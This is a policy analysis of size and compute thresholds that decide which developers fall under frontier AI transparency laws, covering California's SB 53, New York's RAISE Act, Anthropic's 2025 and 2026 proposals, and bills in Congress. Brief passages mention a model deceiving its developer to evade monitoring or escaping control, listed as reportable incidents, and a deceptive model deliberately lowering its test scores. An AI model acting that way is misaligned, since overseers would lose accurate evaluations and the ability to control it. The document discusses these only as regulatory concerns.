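# Revenue and Spending Thresholds for Exempting Smaller Developers from Frontier AI Transparency Rules

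## What a size threshold does in an AI transparency law

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they guard against severe harm, and to tell the government when something goes wrong. Three US states had enacted such laws by August 2026, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Two of these laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, each contain a coverage threshold, a numerical test that determines which developers must comply.

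People disagree about what the threshold should measure. Lawmakers first turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested covering only companies whose yearly revenue or research spending exceeds a certain amount.

### What the laws ask for

SB 53, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), imposes the usual duties. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than a set amount of compute, and a large frontier developer as one that also exceeds a revenue threshold.

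The law's central duty applies only to large developers, which must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer tests whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does if the model could, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property, because a model gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

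Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. A smaller company's report needs only basic product information: a contact address, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months.

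Developers in both groups have 15 days to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or a model that, outside of testing, deceives its developer to evade monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither group may prevent safety staff from reporting serious dangers or retaliate against them for doing so, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Only large frontier developers face the statute's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

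Other regimes look broadly similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that they generally require risk assessment, risk mitigation and public disclosure but set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Whistleblower protection is less consistent. CSIS lists the RAISE Act as lacking it, while Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, says both state laws include it, though the CSIS comparison is more specific.

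These are mostly duties to disclose. A developer largely writes its own framework, and ARI complains that the state laws do not guarantee an adequate one. Even so, testing a model for dangerous abilities and documenting the results takes staff, and small companies have fewer people to do it, which is the reason for the exemption. This reasoning is old. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group whose advice SB 53 draws on, points out that US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping. Banking law instead adds scrutiny for banks with $250 billion or more in assets, because the failure of a very large bank would hurt everyone else.

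### The quantities a threshold can use

Five quantities come up often. Training compute, compute cost and measured capability describe a model, so a test that uses them is model-based. A test that uses research spending or revenue is entity-based because those quantities describe a company.

| Quantity | What it measures | When the developer knows it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | Estimate before training, total at the end | The provider of the computing |
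| Compute cost | Money spent on that computing | Estimate before training, bill afterwards | The provider, or an auditor with the bills |
| Research spending | A company's yearly outlay on AI research and development | Budget in advance, total after the financial year | Auditors; outsiders only if the company publishes it |
| Revenue | A company's yearly income, from everything or from AI alone | After the financial year | Auditors and tax authorities; anyone, for a listed company's gross revenue |
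| Measured capability | Scores on tests of what a model can do | During or after training | Testers with access to the model |

The last two columns, on early knowledge and outside verification, are easy to underestimate. A law can hardly demand good security during training from a developer that learns only after release that the law applies to it. And if only the companies can tell whether the law covers them, many may decide that it does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning of this. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to consider both points when it recommends changes to the definitions each year.

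Developers can estimate training compute before a run starts, because they plan large runs in detail. The usual thresholds are 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union and 10^26 in the American laws. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about ten thousand A100s for a year.

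It is less clear what the compute count should include. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data, because later refinement typically added only about 1 percent. By mid-2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported industry estimates that later refinement made up 10 to 20 percent of the total. SB 53 counts the later phases too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would also count abandoned branches of a project and any "teacher" model whose outputs the developer used to train a cheaper one, a technique called distillation.

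A threshold based on compute cost raises all of these questions and also depends on chip prices. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using a rental price they called optimistic. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) put the same run above $100 million. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed that year, set its cost threshold at $100 million, so a developer near the threshold could have been covered or not depending on whose prices it used.

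Tests of revenue and research spending both need a look-back period, usually the previous year, and a young company can change a great deal in that time. If a start-up with almost no sales trains a very powerful model in February, a test of last year's revenue will treat it as small until the following January, however fast it gains customers. A research spending test can reduce this delay because a company knows its budget in advance. The sample statute that Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted counts money spent last year or planned for this one. A revenue test must also define which revenue counts. Gross revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but it includes income from groceries or advertising as well as from AI. AI-derived revenue is more relevant but harder to measure, because someone has to decide, for example, how much of a search engine's income comes from the model inside it.

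Measured capability is the most direct of the five but the hardest to use. Test scores shift with small changes in the wording of a question, and it is very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler also worry that a company or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the scores. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

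Heim and Koessler think outsiders can check compute much more easily than capability, because a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* leans towards the opposite view, because outsiders can rerun an evaluation but would have to monitor someone's hardware to check compute. Each view seems right for different cases. A researcher can test a released model but not one still in training, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to ask.

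### What the numbers stand for

Lawmakers care about how dangerous a developer's models are and whether the developer can afford to comply. Every number in the table, including the counts of arithmetic operations and the sales figures, is a proxy for one or both of these.

Compute and capability are mainly proxies for danger. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how more training compute tends to produce a more capable model, which in turn tends to pose more risk. Neither relationship is exact, and actual harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. But measures closer to actual harm are harder to take, which is why Koessler et al. would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

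Revenue mainly measures a company's ability to pay. It is a poor measure of danger, since a company can earn billions from harmless software. Training compute also reflects resources, because ten times the compute costs roughly ten times as much, but that link weakens as hardware improves. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, their $70 million run would cost about $35 million by 2026. Research spending falls somewhere in between, because it shows both that a company has money and that it is putting the money into AI.

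Laws often use proxies, and as Ball and Ramakrishnan say, that is not a flaw in itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* offers a sensible default, which is to match the measure to the law's purpose. Revenue or headcount suits a law meant to spare start-ups, and test results suit one meant to prevent misuse. Transparency laws have both purposes, which makes this default awkward to apply. The California legislature said in its findings that it wanted to alert the public to risks from "the very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. These aims are compatible as long as the smaller companies are in fact behind the frontier.

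A threshold can be over-inclusive, covering developers that pose little risk, or under-inclusive, missing developers that pose a great deal. Over-inclusion makes developers pay for paperwork that does little to protect anyone, and regulators, who have few technical staff, spend their time reading it. Under-inclusion leaves the public and the government without disclosures about the models they most need to know about.

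Company-size and compute thresholds can both be over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A company-size threshold can cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying out AI, and it can miss a small firm with an influential model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of such a small firm. A compute threshold can miss a highly capable model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that spent extra computing on reasoning before it answered, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. Raising either kind of threshold reduces over-inclusion but worsens under-inclusion.

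The set of models that a fixed compute threshold covers also changes over time. Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so dangerous models may fall below the threshold. Cheaper chips let more developers exceed it, including ones with less money. Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025, but only a handful had passed 10^26. He cites a projection that 239 models will exceed the higher threshold by 2030. The California legislature anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

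### Joining two tests with "and" or "or"

Because no single threshold is enough, drafters often combine two, and the law's coverage then depends heavily on whether they join them with "and" or "or". SB 53's figures are more than 10^26 operations to train a model and more than $500 million in company revenue. With those figures, "and" would cover only developers that exceed both, such as a technology giant. Using "or" would also cover a start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model well over the compute threshold, and a retailer with $20 billion in revenue and a modest model of its own.

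A law that joins two tests with "and" covers fewer models than one that joins them with "or". SB 1047 used both forms within a few months. LawAI recounts that the May 2024 version covered a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so that the bill would still cover efficient models in later years. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance test and required 10^26 operations *and* a cost above $100 million, to avoid covering models that cost little to train. ARI's 2026 blueprint also uses "and", requiring 10^26 operations and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year.

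The choice also determines whether the law wrongly exempts some developers or wrongly covers others. Under "and", a developer below either threshold is exempt, including the start-up in the example, however dangerous its model is. Under "or", exceeding one threshold is enough for coverage, so the retailer must file reports about a model that nobody considers dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act deals with this partly by leaving room for judgement. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer may try to show that it does not, and the European Commission may designate a model below the line because of its capabilities or reach. This can correct the threshold when it covers models that don't pose systemic risk or misses models that do, but it leaves developers near the line less certain of their status. The Center for Data Innovation,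 a think tank, similarly wants Congress to have the federal government's AI testing centre develop a definition based on capability that changes with the technology.

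## Anthropic's proposed thresholds in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has twice proposed figures for a coverage threshold. In July 2025 it gave rough examples of how big a company should be before a transparency law applies to it. In June 2026 it published a complete test, which covers only developers that meet both a training compute threshold and a financial one. Between the two, it endorsed SB 53, whose threshold differs from both proposals.

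### The July 2025 proposal

Anthropic's post *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 7, 2025) proposed rules that a state, the federal government or an international body could adopt. A covered developer would publish a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework, and certify that it was following it. When it released a model, it would also publish a system card summarising the model's tests and their results. Lying about compliance would be illegal.

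The transparency rules would apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic wanted the law to identify frontier models by "a combination of thresholds" covering training compute, compute cost, test scores, annual revenue and R&D. It also asked for exemptions for smaller developers. Its example cutoffs were annual revenue on the order of $100 million and R&D or capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) on the order of $1 billion a year.

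Anthropic described these figures as examples it had discussed internally, not as recommendations. It invited start-ups to say what the thresholds should be and wanted lawmakers to review them periodically as the technology and the industry changed. Axios's report on the announcement mentioned the $100 million example but not the $1 billion one, so it reads as if Anthropic had proposed thresholds based only on compute and revenue.

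The post is not specific enough to enact as written. It gives no figures for compute, compute cost or evaluation performance, and it leaves unclear whether "a combination" means that a developer must meet all the tests or only one. The start-up with $40 million in revenue and a very large model would be exempt if it had to meet all of them, but covered if one were enough. The request for exemptions suggests that Anthropic meant to exempt small developers regardless of what they had trained. But the same passage also lists revenue and R&D among the things that distinguish a frontier *model*, even though both are facts about a company.

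The "or" between the two money figures is also ambiguous. Anthropic may have meant that a company above either figure should comply, or it may have been offering lawmakers a choice between two measures. A company with $150 million in revenue and $200 million in R&D spending would have to comply under the first reading, but under the second it would be exempt if lawmakers chose the spending measure.

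The post does not define revenue or R&D either. A supermarket chain can pass $100 million in revenue with no AI products, a drug company can spend $1 billion on R&D without training a model, and an electricity company can spend that much on cables. If a company must also have trained a frontier model to be covered, that test excludes such companies and the loose definitions do little harm. If meeting a financial threshold is enough, the definitions largely determine which companies are covered. The post also does not specify a look-back period or how to treat affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company could be either covered or exempt.

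### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said the exemption was meant to spare start-ups and "small developers with models at low risk" of causing a catastrophe or endangering national security. This could mean that small developers' models are generally low-risk, or that the law should spare those small developers whose models are low-risk. A revenue threshold fits only the first reading, because it exempts a small company regardless of its model's risk. The post offers no evidence that small developers' models are generally low-risk. Lawfare describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing repeatedly for lower hurdles for young companies that are not working at the frontier, which ties the exemption to distance from the frontier as well as to size.

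The other reasons concern the rules as a whole. Anthropic expected agreed safety standards and good evaluation methods to take months or years to develop, and wanted rules in place in the meantime. It opposed rigid government standards because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had policies similar to its own, so the law would mostly stop them from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary. Although Anthropic didn't put it that way, this supports a high threshold, because large laboratories would be writing down what they already did, while a start-up might be writing its first framework.

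### The SB 53 endorsement and the December 2025 proposal

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, about three weeks before it became law. The company called the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology developed.

In its endorsement, Anthropic describes the bill as using training compute to choose which AI systems to regulate. That is right for models but incomplete for developers, because the heaviest duties in SB 53 as enacted also depend on revenue of more than $500 million, five times Anthropic's July example. Anthropic doesn't mention the revenue figure in the endorsement, but it praises the exemption, saying that start-ups and smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". This claim is plainer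 than the one in July, and evidence could contradict it.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, Anthropic restated its proposal for a federal law. It kept much the same main duties but dropped the figures and the list of measures, saying only that the requirements should apply to "established frontier developers building the most capable models". The word "established" is new and fits poorly with the July examples. A laboratory founded last year with several billion dollars from investors is hardly established, but it could easily spend $1 billion a year on R&D.

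### The June 2026 framework

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, settles most of these questions. It addresses the US federal government first, though Anthropic invites other governments to adapt it. A covered developer is one that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops AI models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

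The start-up with $40 million in revenue is therefore exempt, unless it spends more than $1 billion of its investors' money on AI research a year. A new laboratory with no sales and a $2 billion research budget must comply as soon as it develops a large enough model. The spending test covers young companies like this that a revenue test would exempt. A retailer with $20 billion in sales and a model trained with just over 10^25 operations is exempt if it earns and spends little on AI.

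The compute condition is easy to meet. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost only about $7 million. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research and trains general-purpose models will almost certainly have done a run that large. For most developers, coverage therefore depends on the revenue and spending conditions. The compute condition mainly excludes companies that earn or spend heavily on AI without training large models.

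Anthropic's test also has only one tier, unlike SB 53, which gives smaller frontier developers some duties. Under the framework, a developer below both the revenue and spending thresholds has no duties, even if it trains a model using far more than 10^26 operations.

The framework does not define AI-derived revenue, so it is unclear how to count revenue from a search engine with a built-in model. It also does not mention affiliates or specify whether buying chips counts as research spending. The $500 million revenue threshold is adjusted for inflation but the $1 billion spending threshold is not, so rising prices would slowly make the spending test stricter.

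A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academics and civil society. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may come to need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capability might make sense. But if lawmakers replaced the compute condition with a capability test and kept the revenue and spending conditions, a small company with a dangerous and very efficient model would still be exempt.

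### What changed between the two proposals

| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One of the measures, no figure | More than 10^25 operations |
| Compute cost | One of the measures, no figure | Not used |
| Measured capability | One of the measures, no figure | Possible later addition |
| Revenue | On the order of $100 million a year, from any source or from AI | More than $500 million a year from AI, rising with inflation |
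| Research spending | On the order of $1 billion a year, on any R&D or on AI | More than $1 billion a year on AI |
| Capital spending | Same figure, as an alternative to R&D | Not used |
| How the tests combine | Unclear | Compute, and either revenue or research spending |
| Review | Periodic | At least once a year |
| Duties | Safety framework, system cards, no false statements | These, plus regular risk reports, incident reports, outside evaluation and security |

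Nearly every change to the revenue and spending tests narrows coverage. The fivefold rise in the revenue figure matters most for companies with between $100 million and $500 million in AI revenue, less than $1 billion in AI research spending, and a model above 10^25 operations. The 2026 test would exempt these companies, which the 2025 proposal would have covered if meeting either of its example figures was enough. Counting only AI revenue and AI research spending also excludes large firms from other industries. With capital expenditure dropped, building a data centre no longer brings a developer under the rules by itself.

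Anthropic gave no compute figure of its own in 2025, but its 2026 proposal of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the SB 53 threshold it accepted in September 2025. The lower threshold is consistent with the concern it expressed then that the law might miss some powerful models.

The duties grew far more than the thresholds. A covered developer would publish a risk report every six months, certify its compliance every year and report serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. It would also run a security programme and regularly test its defences. Penalties would rise with global revenue and with repeated violations. The government would have some means to block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic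 sets out several designs for this.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, justifies the heavier duties by citing the thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered. It concludes that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Amodei gives the fuller argument in an essay of the same name. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules would probably have missed the real dangers while creating pointless paperwork. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to regulate AI models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and a power to stop unsafe releases.

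Neither the framework's chapter on developers' obligations nor the summary mentions the 2025 thresholds or explains why they changed. The closest thing to a reason is a remark that the scope reflects Anthropic's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". That might justify having a compute threshold, but it doesn't explain the choice of 10^25 or the $500 million revenue figure. Any further explanation is a guess. The revenue figure most likely comes from SB 53, since the framework also takes its definition of catastrophic risk from that law. The heavier duties might be another reason to exempt more companies, because outside evaluation and a security programme cost more than publishing documents.

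### The draft bill and Amodei's November essay

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* said that the bill represents the proposals in the June framework. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These figures limit when the government may act against a model and are not coverage thresholds, which determine which developers must file reports.

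David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, immediately objected to the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, writing that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post. His concern about the number has some basis, since EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. But the June test also requires a developer to exceed a revenue or spending threshold. If the bill keeps those conditions, a start-up stays exempt until it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

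The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Combined with the June thresholds, this could leave small frontier developers with fewer duties than they have now, because they could lose the lighter SB 53 duties without gaining any federal ones. Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

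Amodei's own essays give less detail about scope than the framework does. In June he wrote only that models above "a threshold of compute" should undergo mandatory testing, and he did not mention revenue or spending. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation built on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Its opening summary of these principles gives no figure for compute, revenue or research spending. Sacks attacked a 10^25 cutoff again on November 30, after the essay appeared. That cutoff matches the June framework, and EconoTimes does not attribute it to the essay.

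*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the November essay in which Amodei says that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If Congress followed that advice, a federal threshold would matter less, because a state could still regulate developers that the federal law exempted.

### Whether the thresholds would cover Anthropic

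According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the test Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

Under SB 53, only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and Anthropic published one to comply as the law took effect. This implies that Anthropic judged its annual revenue to have passed $500 million by the end of 2025, at least five times the example threshold it had given that July. Nearly all of its income comes from AI, so limiting the test to AI-derived revenue did not exempt it.

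The Next Web's list may be incomplete. Anthropic names Microsoft among the laboratories that release frontier models, and a developer needs to exceed only one of the two financial thresholds. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it could dispute how much comes from AI, but it would still have to comply if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

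## The thresholds in California, New York and Congress

California and New York now use the same test: they define a frontier model by 10^26 operations of training compute and reserve the full duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's first frontier AI bill and New York's original act both measured the cost of computing, and SB 53 initially used training compute alone. In Congress, a June 2026 draft used the same $500 million figure, and a July bill replaced it with a joint test of revenue and AI spending.

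### California

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to developers that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train a model. It had no revenue threshold, so a start-up that spent its investors' money on such a training run would have had the same duties as Google.

Those duties went well beyond disclosure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing on the later bill, developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began, a way to shut the model down, and outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, who wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading, vetoed the earlier bill and convened the working group whose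 report guided SB 53.

A threshold in dollars of computing exempts larger models as chips get cheaper, so the cost condition in SB 1047 would have loosened over time. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations would have met the compute condition but not the cost condition. At half that price, which their trend implies for 2026, $100 million buys about 2.9 × 10^26 operations.

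SB 53 dropped the cost condition. The July 8, 2025 version defined a large developer as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and it gave all large developers the same duties. At the July 16 hearing, the committee amended the bill to add a second condition, annual revenue of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

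Anthropic had published the same $100 million figure as an example nine days earlier. Its proposal may have influenced the amendments, but a matching round number is weak evidence of that, and the committee's summary of the amendments doesn't mention the proposal.

In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection issued a second analysis under the same title. It lists an increase in the threshold from $100 million to $500 million among several changes lawmakers had made to address opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wanted further amendments. The analysis does not specify which of them, if any, asked for the higher threshold. The changes also removed the independent audits planned for 2030 and cut the maximum penalty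 from $10 million to $1 million.

By September, the bill had a higher revenue threshold for full duties and a new tier of light duties below it. Under the July amendments, a developer with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties, whatever it had trained. The September version gave every developer above 10^26 operations at least light duties. Above that compute level, a developer with $300 million in revenue therefore went from full duties to light ones, and a developer with no revenue went from none to light ones.

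Lawmakers also changed which of a company's models the bill covered. Under the July version, a single training run above 10^26 operations made a company a large developer, and its duties extended to its general-purpose models of any size. It could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk from its safety protocol, but it had to describe how it did so. The September version excludes every model below the compute threshold. A large developer that releases an efficient model like OpenAI's o1-mini does not have to report on it, no matter how capable it is.

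Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The $500 million threshold applies to gross revenue from any source in the preceding calendar year, according to the enacted text archived by AGORA. It includes the revenue of affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a large group counts as large. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share a controlling owner with it.

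A frontier developer below $500 million must still file basic reports on new models, report incidents and protect safety staff. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If it redacts a published document, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. None of these duties requires a risk assessment, so a company in this tier could comply without testing its model for dangerous abilities.

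### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

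The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article, so descriptions of RAISE as a law based on compute cost are out of date.

According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that version defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train, or one made by distilling such a model. It defined a large developer as a company that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

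The $5 million figure could matter only for distilled models, since every other frontier model had by definition cost more than $100 million. The $100 million total protected small companies that used distillation. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling another company's frontier model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. The distillation clause therefore applied mainly to companies that were already spending heavily, and it stopped them from treating a cheaper copy of their best model as an unregulated product.

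The amendment removed the cost condition and the distillation clause. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. As in California, the compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed the threshold after its original training run.

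The change reduced the duties of some companies and increased those of others. A start-up with no sales that spends $300 million on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would have been a large developer under the original act. It would have needed an outside audit every year and could not have deployed a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, it must publish a basic report and report incidents. A company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $80 million has the full duties under the amended act. The original act would not have covered that model because it cost too little to train.

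The amendment also lightened the full duties by dropping the audits and the ban on risky deployment for all developers. It cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. It also deleted the act's whistleblower section, as Cooley reports, so CSIS was right that New York lacks these protections and Sexton was wrong.

New York's act differs from California's in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents, while California allows 15 days. Large developers must pay a fee and give the state's Department of Financial Services a statement identifying certain owners before they may develop or operate a frontier model in New York. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state that do academic research, and this exemption does not depend on money or compute. The act takes effect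 on January 1, 2027.

### Congress

Supporters of federal legislation want one national standard so that developers don't face different rules in each state. Besides the laws in California and New York, Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft adopts California's compute threshold and its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Unlike California's rules, it counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company below that figure could train a model of any size without having to publish a report on it or tell the government about an incident.

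The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A laboratory without sales could therefore have lost its light duties under SB 53 without gaining any federal ones.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act or H.R. 9925, on July 23. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft, but its thresholds are quite different. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets up three tiers:

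- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It needs no minimum revenue or spending.
- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the past 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related development spending over the same period.

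Both totals include affiliates, and the 36 months are counted back from the first day of each month. The bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out subsidiaries a company owns directly. The omission is probably a drafting mistake, since SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control.

These figures cover a three-year look-back period, so they are lower than they seem next to annual figures. A developer reaches the large tier by averaging about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in AI spending a year, and the very large tier by averaging about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion.

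In the large tier, the spending condition mostly determines which companies qualify, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI over three years will usually have at least $50 million in revenue. The exceptions are laboratories that are funded by investment and have little or nothing to sell yet, which the revenue condition moves into the lowest tier. In the very large tier, both conditions can matter. A developer that spent $15 billion on AI over three years but had only $4 billion in revenue would be large, not very large.

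The bill counts spending on developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company records it as an expense or as an asset. That should stop a developer from lowering its total by treating the training chips it buys as a capital investment. Anthropic's June framework leaves open whether spending recorded as an asset counts.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. It must also register with the Department of Commerce and pay a fee. A very large developer must also retain a licensed independent organisation to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate and to report at least every six months.

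The lowest tier is stricter than California's. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Such incidents include any loss of control over a model and any unauthorised access to its weights, while SB 53 counts these events only if they cause death or injury. Small developers, too, face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a frontier developer of any size to suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

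Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, defended the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on July 23. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, was pushing for a committee session in September to amend and vote on the bill, and for new language on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

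### Who may change the numbers

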